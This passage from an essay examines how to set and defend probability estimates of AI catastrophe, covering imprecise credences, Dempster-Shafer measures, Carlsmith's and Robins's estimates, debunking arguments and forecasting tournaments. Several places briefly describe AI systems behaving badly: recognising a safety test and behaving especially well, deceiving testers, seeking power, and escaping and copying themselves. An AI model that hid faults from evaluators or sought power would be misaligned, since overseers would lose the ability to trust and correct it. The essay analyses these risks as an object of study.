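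The strength of this reply depends on how people set the ends of the range. Raising the upper end from 25% to 30% changes the updated figure from 77% to 81%, which will rarely matter. Moving the lower end from 0.1% to one in a million is a larger change, and someone who wants to show that a precaution isn't clearly worthwhile could do so by including a more extreme sceptic in the set. The forecaster then has to explain why that sceptic is unreasonable, which raises the same question about permissible priors that objective Bayesians couldn't settle.

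### Ranges that never narrow

Someone can avoid choosing the ends of the range by allowing every probability from 0 to 1, but they can then never learn anything about the claim. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

This happens because any credence after an update could have come from some prior. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a prior of 0.1% leads to about 1%, a prior of 9% leads to about 50%, and a prior of 91% leads to about 99%. A set that contains every prior therefore still covers every credence after the update. Excluding 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to them.

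Joyce's own example is a coin of unknown bias. Suppose it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. Most people would expect heads next, but the set includes a member that starts as if one head and a million tails had already been observed. That member still gives heads only a 0.1% chance, and others give it even less. Likewise, a person who started with the full range for threatening inventions would learn nothing from 81 safe ones, or from 81 million.

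Joyce accepts inertia in cases like the coin, but Vallinder argues that it spreads to almost everything. If a credal set must include every probability function compatible with the evidence, then someone with little evidence must start with nearly all of them, and new evidence will leave almost all their ranges unchanged. To avoid this, they have to leave out some functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. But then the starting set is partly a matter of personal choice, and the view loses much of its advantage over choosing a precise prior.

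Walley was untroubled by the problem. He thought a range from 0 to 1 was a fitting model of complete ignorance, which is itself a "rather trivial" state, and that sets which claim only slightly more can still learn. The beta distribution from the section on base rates shows how. Suppose a forecaster requires *a* + *b* to equal 2 but lets *a* be anything between 0 and 2. Before any trials, the risk from the next threatening invention could be anything from 0 to 100%. After 81 safe inventions, the upper limit is

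$$\frac{2}{2+81}\approx 2.4\%$$

and the lower limit is still 0. So an imprecise Bayesian can start with the full range for the next case and still learn from experience. The forecaster pays for this by fixing the total at 2, which sets the speed of learning. With a total of 100, the upper limit would be 55%. Vallinder's conclusion therefore holds even here, since no evidence picked the 2. It does seem a smaller assumption than choosing both *a* and *b*.

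### Learning that widens a range

The philosopher Roger White objects that new evidence can turn a precise credence into a useless range, an effect called dilation. In his example, a person knows nothing about some claim, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can see which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with "true" facing up.

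Before the toss, the person was 50% confident of heads. "True" faces up if the claim is true and the coin landed heads, or if the claim is false and the coin landed tails. If *x* is a credence in the claim, the new credence in heads is

$$\frac{x/2}{x/2+(1-x)/2}=x$$

The person's credence in the claim runs from 0 to 1, so their credence that the fair coin landed heads now does too. If "false" had faced up, the new credence would have been 1 − *x*, which also runs from 0 to 1. They could have predicted this loss of confidence before the toss. White thinks this is absurd, because someone who knows they will soon have a particular credence, whatever they learn, should apparently have it already.

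But each member of the set responds correctly. On seeing "true", somebody who was 90% sure of the claim should become 90% sure of heads, and somebody who was 10% sure should become 10% sure. The word is irrelevant to the coin only for a person who gives the claim exactly 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two words leave the person in different belief states, even though the ranges are identical. After seeing "true", every member holds that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, while after "false", every member holds that it landed heads if and only if the claim is false. If White then reveals that the claim is true, the person will be certain of heads if the word was "true" and of tails if it was "false".

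Something similar could happen with a safety test. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% probability but can't decide whether dangerous AI systems tend to fail the test or to recognise it and behave especially well.

| View of the test | Chance of a pass if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a pass if not | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems tend to fail | 30% | 60% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
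| Dangerous systems hide their faults | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

A pass turns 5% into a range of 2.6% to 9.5%, and a fail turns it into 2.9% to 8.4%. The widening doesn't look absurd to me here, because the forecaster has learned the result without knowing whether it should raise or lower the estimate. To use the result, the forecaster would first need to find out whether AI systems can recognise the test.

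Dilation may not be unique to credal sets. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational according to a much broader class of theories. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which sets are reasonable, would avoid dilation. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a precise Bayesian's decision worse in expectation, and dilation undermines that guarantee.

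### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends another alternative to p(doom), two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief, in this theory, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

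The earlier example of a die with three hidden sides comes from Lohn's brief. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, and the difference comes from the three hidden sides. Lohn represents an expert's view of AI catastrophe the same way, as a triplet of certainty in catastrophe (*C*), certainty in no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

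For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities. Lohn warns that this doesn't always hold once someone combines conflicting evidence from several sources. The theory works best when the evidence concerns a source's reliability. If an 80% reliable witness accuses Colonel Mustard, the Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the Belief in his innocence isn't 20%, because an unreliable witness might have accused him correctly by luck.

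To get from a triplet to an ordinary probability, Lohn uses the formula

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

Very different triplets can therefore produce the same probability, and two people with the same Belief can arrive at very different probabilities. Lohn takes the figures of 0.1% and 25% from the study of sceptics and worried experts, and shows that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. In the table, both have a Belief of 0.05%, but the sceptic finds substantial evidence against catastrophe and the worried expert finds almost none.

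| Case | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
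| Worried expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

The last column shows how much the estimates depend on the formula. Lohn's version divides ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence, which for the die means assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Splitting ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives *C* + *I*/2. The estimate of the expert with almost total ignorance then rises from 25% to about 50%, and the sceptic's rises from 0.1% to 25%. Their disagreement shrinks from 250-fold to twofold, although neither has changed their mind about the evidence.

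Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like a uniform prior of 0.5, but that describes the even split better than it describes the formula. The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. Changing the triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) to (0.002, 0.002, 0.996) moves the probability from 25% to 50%, and for complete ignorance the formula divides zero by zero. An expert who knows almost nothing about AI catastrophe would therefore get a probability that depends almost entirely on two tiny numbers that they could not estimate reliably.

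So it is mathematically possible that the two groups shared the same Belief, but this doesn't show that they did. Lohn acknowledges this and suspects that their Beliefs did differ, since the groups gave different kinds of reasons. Still, two people may agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is while disagreeing about the case against it, and a single number can't show where they agree and where they differ.

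### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%, and both assign everything else to certainty that it won't happen. Their triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Lohn multiplies them together, treating the experts as independent sources:

| | First expert: catastrophe, 0.15 | First expert: no catastrophe, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Second expert: catastrophe, 0.2** | 0.03, agreement | 0.17, conflict |
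| **Second expert: no catastrophe, 0.8** | 0.12, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2%. Because no ignorance is left, the Plausibility is also about 4.2%. Ronald Yager's rule instead turns the conflict into ignorance, which gives the triplet (0.03, 0.68, 0.29). Belief is then 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

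Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did, which makes sense if they have separate evidence against catastrophe, since the combined evidence should be stronger. The calculation is the same as multiplying their odds. If the two experts have read the same papers, this would count the evidence twice. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging, which gives about 17% with equal weights.

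The result also changes if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% stand for ignorance. Their answers then don't conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The same "15%" and "20%" can therefore lead to a Belief of 3%, 4.2%, 17% or 32%, which is a good reason to ask experts what they mean before combining their answers.

Dempster's rule can also give very bad results when sources conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule would assign almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems far more sensible here.

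Even with a single body of evidence, a person has to choose an updating rule. Martin (2022) points out that a belief function, the mathematical object behind these Beliefs, has its own credal set. A person can update the function by Dempster's rule or apply Bayes' theorem to each probability distribution in the set, and the two methods behave differently. Lohn accepts that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

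High Plausibility is also easy to misread. A Plausibility of 99.7% means only that there is hardly any evidence against a catastrophe. The same expert's Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%, so anyone who reports one figure should report the other. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and encourage stronger policy.

Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on any of these formulas. When experts give a probability, policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. That would distinguish an expert who says 1% after finding good reasons to expect safety from one who says 1% after finding no evidence either way. The answers would still be judgements, since no rule converts the second-species argument, or the slow spread of electricity, into a value for *C* or *N*.

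## Intuitions of plausibility as a basis for priors

Intuitionists about priors think that a prior ultimately rests on a direct judgement of how plausible a hypothesis is. On this view, if a person understands the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036 and finds it far-fetched, that reaction is itself a reason for a low prior, just as another person's sense that the claim is quite likely is a reason for a higher one.

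Carnap came to a version of this view after decades of looking for formulas. In *Inductive Logic and Inductive Intuition* (1968), he wrote that our reasons for accepting the axioms of a theory of induction come from inductive intuition, an ability to recognise which ways of learning from experience are sound. He compared this with deduction, where a teacher can't prove the rules of logic to a student who never sees that any inference is valid, because the proof would use those rules. Carnap didn't think inductive intuition was infallible.

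Timothy Williamson (not Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy) gives plausibility a larger role in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He takes the probability of a hypothesis to be its probability given everything a person knows, starting from an initial distribution that measures roughly how plausible hypotheses are in themselves, before any investigation. He offers no formula for this distribution. He responds to the complaint that this is vague by arguing that other Bayesians call a prior "reasonable" when it fits their own sense of what is plausible, so their theories are just as vague, but less obviously so.

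According to Michael Huemer's principle, which covers beliefs of every kind, if something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it, unless they also have a defeater. A defeater can be evidence that the claim is false or that how things seem to the person is a poor guide on this subject. Huemer argues that nobody can reject the principle without relying on it, because they would base the rejection on premises that seem true to them.

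### Who checks the formulas?

The best argument for intuitionism is that people accept or reject every formula for priors by judging whether its results are plausible. Dividing 0 disasters by 81 threatening inventions gives a risk of 0%, which nearly everyone rejects as too confident. Davidson gave up Laplace's rule for AGI partly because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. Carnap rejected giving every complete description of the world equal probability because anyone who did so would never learn from experience. None of them derived the rejection from a second formula, which would itself have needed justification.

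This seems right, but the judgements in the argument are all about gross errors, so it supports little more than using intuition to reject absurd priors. A shopkeeper can tell that a scale is broken when it shows 40 kilograms for a bag of flour, without being able to guess the bag's weight to the nearest 10 grams. Similarly, knowing that 91% was absurd in 1956 doesn't help anyone choose between 0.12% and 20% for an AI catastrophe today. Evidence can also correct intuition. A person may start with a hunch about extinction from natural causes and give it up after seeing what 200,000 years of survival imply.

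Huemer's principle has a similar limit. It seems nearly certain to Yudkowsky that superintelligence built with present methods would be disastrous, while the idea seems silly to others. Under the principle, how things seem gives each side some justification. The dispute then depends on defeaters, and in particular on whether anyone's sense of plausibility is reliable on this subject.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

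Even careful published estimates rely heavily on intuition. In 2021 Carlsmith gave these credences to the six premises of his argument about power-seeking AI. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
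| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

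The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is 5.1%. He gives reasons for each probability, but no rule leads from those reasons to 40% instead of 30% or 60%. He calls the result "highly-unstable" and subjective. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

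The number of premises may also have affected the overall probability. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single premise can't get above 53% with six premises, or above 31% with eleven. Carlsmith therefore restated the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

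### Feelings that lag behind

Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explains that he had given the relevant kind of AI a 65% chance of arriving, so a total risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once it arrived. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him.

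He attributes this to having accepted certain predictions intellectually while his gut feelings had not changed. He noticed the same thing when considering whether we live in a computer simulation. In 2022, a friend remarked that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. In April 2023, researchers published an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. Reading it made him more inclined to believe that he was in a simulation, although he had fully expected experiments like this one.

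Feelings of this kind can make a person's credences inconsistent. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next big AI model will be frighteningly capable. From a distance, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which comes to 18% overall. But they also know that they would say 50% if they met such a model, and they trust that reaction. Then they should already say

$$0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.1=42\%$$

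The general rule is that a credence should equal the average of the credences a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This limits how far anyone can expect to move. Let *p* be the present credence and *q* the chance that it will rise to at least *x* times *p*. Those futures alone contribute at least *q* × *x* × *p* to the average, and the average is *p*, so

$$q\le\frac{1}{x}$$

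A person should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double. This rule constrains extreme views most. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million, so he should have thought there was at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that evidence would ever raise his estimate to 1%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever fall to 99%.

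It can be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. The person expects, with 80% probability, to see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, Carlsmith's 5% could have risen to about 8% just because powerful AI was clearly on its way, but it couldn't have passed 10% for that reason alone. He allows that he may have seen enough worrying evidence in between to explain the rest of the increase, but he also considers a simpler explanation, that his first estimate was wrong.

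This depends on whether the later reaction deserves trust. Carlsmith offers a counterexample: people with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen more. But seeing more is different from being more frightened. Carlsmith writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count while a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means. The probability of a catastrophe is much more like the count than like the soldier's knowledge. If feelings respond this poorly to what a person already knows, there is reason to discount calm as well as alarm.

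### A model and its discounts

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published an unusually complete record of how he arrived at his numbers. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) admitted that he had reached his earlier estimate, between 1% and 5%, "mostly through vibes". He then worked through eleven claims that Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme on AI risk, had collected as possible reasons to reject doom. For example, he gave a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040 and a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness with it. He gave an 80% chance that the future will go well if people align superintelligence, and said he based that figure on "nothing but vibes".

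Multiplying everything gave a 30.63% chance of doom. Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed. The result was 2.76%. A year later, he gave the article's figures as 37.5% before the discounts and 3.38% after them, and recalled that the higher number had seemed far too high to him.

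Robins made a mathematical slip in applying the discounts. He called them Bayes factors, or likelihood ratios, which multiply odds, but he multiplied the probability itself. A probability of 37.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.6. Multiplying those odds by the combined factor of 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. With Robins's method, the result could not have exceeded 9%, even if his model had given 100%. One reader noticed this limit and guessed that he might have chosen other factors if the model had come out differently.

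An intuitionist could defend Robins by arguing that if judgements of plausibility can overrule a formula, a strong sense that 37.5% is too high can overrule a model. But Robins had also filled in the model by intuition, and his final answer fell in the middle of the range he had believed before he started, which he himself said should make readers suspicious. A model can correct a person's hunches only if they are prepared to accept an answer they don't like, and it would have helped if he had fixed the discounts before seeing the total.

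Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported that his model now gave 42.22%. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with a weighted average, in which the superforecasters' median of 0.88% got a weight of 60%:

$$0.4\times 42.22\%+0.6\times 0.88\%\approx 17.42\%$$

The old discounts would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%, so almost all of the increase came from a change in how he corrected the model. He acknowledged this and described the 60% as largely arbitrary. The two numbers he averaged also measure different things, since the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

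By the rule above, someone at 3.38% should have seen at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%. Robins could reply, as Carlsmith does, that it is better to admit a mistake than to protect an old number. That is good advice, but it also suggests that intuition about this subject gives a rough order of magnitude at best. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* describes Robins moving from 3% to 8% during one debate.

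### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for good expert intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert notices predict what happens, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

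Estimates of AI catastrophe fail the second condition. Nobody has forecast such a catastrophe and been proved right, and someone who has correctly predicted every year for twenty years that none would happen has had feedback only about the years before very capable AI existed. The first condition is harder to judge. There may well be regularities in how AI systems behave as they become more capable, but no one can yet know which of today's patterns will continue once the systems can outplan the people who test them.

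Some of the intuitions behind an estimate are more reliable. A researcher who trains models every week quickly learns whether a guess about their behaviour was right, so Hubinger's sense of how a present model will respond to a change in training could be a skill. But his figure of more than 10% also depends on what superintelligence would do, which he has had no practice predicting. Similarly, an economist may have a well-founded sense of how slowly firms adopt new machines but no special insight into machines that can run a firm. Kahneman and Klein called this uneven skill within a subject fractionated expertise. It is risky because people rarely notice when they have left the part of a subject they know well.

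Intuitionists can object that Carnap meant intuitions about principles of reasoning, such as the recognition that evidence should change expectations. These are closer to logic than a nurse's sense that a patient has an infection, which is a prediction learned from earlier patients, and they don't need feedback. But a number such as 10% for extinction within ten years is also a prediction, so the intuition behind it needs the kind of training that makes predictions good. If that intuition fails both conditions, the number could still be right, but there is no longer the usual reason to give an expert's hunch more weight than anyone else's.

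### The debunking argument

A more hostile challenge is that people hold their views about AI because of who they are and whom they know. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. A person's credence in an AI catastrophe depends heavily on some factor, such as the friends they made in their twenties.
2. That factor has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. If a credence depends heavily on a factor that has no bearing on the truth of the claim, the person should lose confidence in it.
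4. So the person should lose confidence in their credence.

Vavova (*Irrelevant Influences*, 2016) calls such factors irrelevant influences and discusses a well-known example. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

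The third premise is too strong as it stands. Irrelevant factors have influenced every belief anyone holds, so the premise would require people to doubt everything. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins by distinguishing the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. He believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory is both a cause of the belief and a good reason for it. Similarly, someone may have heard the arguments about AI only because of a friend, and the arguments could still be good. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin even said that people whose upbringing led them to a well-supported belief can just count themselves lucky.

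Vavova thinks that Dworkin goes too far. If I learn that a hypnotist made me believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, I should doubt it, even though the hypnotist's activities tell me nothing about Maine. (The capital is Augusta.) Her solution is that an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence of error, which it sometimes is and sometimes isn't. The third premise then becomes:

- If learning about the factor gives a person good reason to think they have made a mistake, they should lose confidence accordingly.

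This version avoids general scepticism, but the accuser must also show how the factor would lead someone into error. As Silva (2016) points out, learning where a belief came from can instead strengthen it, for instance when the fact itself caused the belief. If Hubinger became worried because he watched models deceive their testers, the history of his belief counts in its favour.

White doubts that irrelevant influences are a problem in themselves. According to Vavova, he thinks Cohen's real problem is that equally able people disagree with him, and that his having gone to Oxford only draws attention to this. For AI, the two explanations are hard to separate, since people shaped by different influences do disagree. But the remedies differ. A forecaster should find out what the other side knows if the problem is disagreement, and look at how they gathered and weighed their own evidence if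 the problem is bias.

Vavova argues that this problem can affect even permissivists, who think that the same evidence can support more than one rational credence, because they can still break their own rules. For example, a forecaster may believe in giving every objection a fair hearing but fail to do so under pressure from friends.

### Influences on the worried side

Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that he is too, having chosen to work on the subject. This could plausibly lead to error because a community filters arguments as well as people. Suppose a group pays its members to look for reasons to worry about AI, and would have found ten such reasons whether or not the danger was real. Hearing all ten is then no evidence of danger beyond the merits of each argument. One critic within this community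 noticed that moving to the San Francisco area, where many of its members live, tends to raise people's estimates of the risk. One reply was that pressure elsewhere pushes more strongly the other way, and that it is hard to take a risk seriously emotionally when it is so new and sounds like science fiction.

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed account of how AI escapes, copies itself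 and builds a weapon could raise people's estimates of catastrophe in the same way.

The appeal of catastrophe stories is weaker evidence against fears about AI than it first appears. Robins at first thought the long record of failed prophecies counted against the danger. He later decided that most of those prophets had little connection to the science they warned about, whereas prominent researchers are among those now warning about AI. This difference strengthens the case for worry, although scientists are as drawn to gripping stories as anyone else.

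### Influences on the sceptical side

People expect the world to stay roughly as it is. In most years this expectation serves them well, and Robins cites "nothing ever happens" as an attitude that is usually right. But it leads to error when the conditions that kept the world stable change, and people who rely on it will be slow to notice. Carlsmith's gut feelings are an example of this slowness, even though he was trying to notice such changes.

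Money can push estimates down too. Companies that sell AI have an interest in believing that it is safe, and researchers may not want to think that their life's work could kill people. In 2025 Robins took the developers' behaviour as evidence of safety, reasoning that they would stop if they thought their own children would die. A year later he called this naive, because developers may accept a risk for the benefits, or carry on because their rivals will. Financial interests can also push estimates up, since a company may attract attention and investment by describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous, and some people earn their living by working on the danger. So we can't tell which way an estimate is wrong just from knowing that money is involved.

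Gowers describes a less familiar influence in his October 2026 account. He had avoided reading about AI risk partly because doing so might leave him with obligations to his grandson. He would be obliged to act, for example, if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, which he notes isn't an extreme estimate in some circles. He compared this avoidance with never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which people had told him nobody could read without becoming a vegetarian. He went on eating meat with only slight discomfort.

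His account shows how the error would arise. Gowers avoided arguments he didn't know rather than misjudging the ones he did, so he kept using objections that other people had answered in print long before. This changed when he agreed to join the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman had founded after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. A colleague gave Gowers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had resisted for the same reason as Singer's book, and he read it within 24 hours. He now takes the danger more seriously but remains too uncertain to argue for any particular view. His new position could also bias him, since few people like to conclude that the cause they have just joined is unimportant.

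Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls situations like Gowers's "gray cases". In these cases, learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives a person cause for concern and a practical reason to do something about it, but doesn't require them to give up the belief. The obvious response is to read what one has been avoiding. The same applies to a worried researcher who has never read a good economist on how slowly technology spreads.

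These explanations apply to our own views too, though it is tempting to use them only on other people's. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how far someone can keep a disputed belief by attributing their opponents' views to bias. In disputes about AI, this strategy mostly cancels out because both sides can use it. Sceptics can say that worried people have spent too long with each other, and worried people can say that sceptics can't imagine change. If both are right, each side has a reason to doubt its own view as well as the other's.

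### How far to retreat

Losing confidence in a yes-or-no belief means believing it less. It is less clear what it means to lose confidence in a credence of 0.12% or 20%. One way to make it precise is to let *r* be the probability that a person's judgement *p* is a good response to the evidence, and *b* the credence they would fall back on if it isn't. The corrected credence is then

$$r\,p+(1-r)\,b$$

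Robins used this formula in 2026, with *r* at 40% and the superforecasters' 0.88% as the fallback. The table applies it to a worried person and a sceptic who each give their own judgement a 50% chance of being sound.

| Original credence | Corrected, falling back on 0.5% | Corrected, falling back on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| 0.12% | 0.31% | 2.6% |

Self-doubt lowers the worried person's estimate from 20% to a little over 10%, with hardly any difference between fallbacks. The sceptic's much lower estimate is more sensitive to the choice of fallback, and falling back on 5% multiplies it by 21. To stay near 0.12%, the sceptic needs either great confidence in their own judgement or a fallback that is almost as low.

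The formula also shows why debunking can't replace a theory of priors. Debunking gives people a reason to move away from a credence that a bias produced, but they still need a fallback credence, which is itself a prior. A forecaster could take that prior from other people's estimates, as Robins did, provided that the same influences haven't shaped those estimates too.

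## What forecasting studies show about these priors

A forecaster who falls back on other people's estimates has to decide whose to use. In 2022, the typical AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century was about eight times the typical superforecaster's. The Forecasting Research Institute has been trying to find out why the two groups disagree.

### The 2022 tournament

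Those estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked through a long list of questions in four stages, explaining their forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers had to reward other things. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money by writing arguments that persuaded others, by forecasting smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and by guessing what other participants would say. Guessing other participants' answers well shows that someone understands the panel, but it doesn't show that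 they are right about the world.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

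A theorem of Robert Aumann's makes this disagreement look strange. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational Bayesians with the same prior, whose posteriors are common knowledge among them, must have the same posterior. So if people keep disagreeing after they have all stated their probabilities, either their priors differ, or they doubt each other's reports or reasoning, or somebody is reasoning badly, and we can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right.

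Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, partly blamed the format. The discussion was spread over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered this to between 20% and 25%, which he described as the lowest he could intuitively go. If he was averaging his original estimate with the experts' 3%, he gave his own a weight of about 65%. He also pointed out that he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to defer to each other.

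Waiting won't settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts either. The superforecasters' view gives humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts' view gives it 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each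 person had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position.

The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
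|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explained little of even the small movement in the medians. The sceptics' average fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one because they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The organisers had also selected people for their extreme views, and people selected this way tend to move back towards the middle even without a debate.

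The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because in a survey at the end each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and the concerned participants said that survival would require many things to go right. This is the same difference in framing that earlier turned the same even odds into 6.25% or 93.75%.

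People are stubborn in debates about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### The best question they could find

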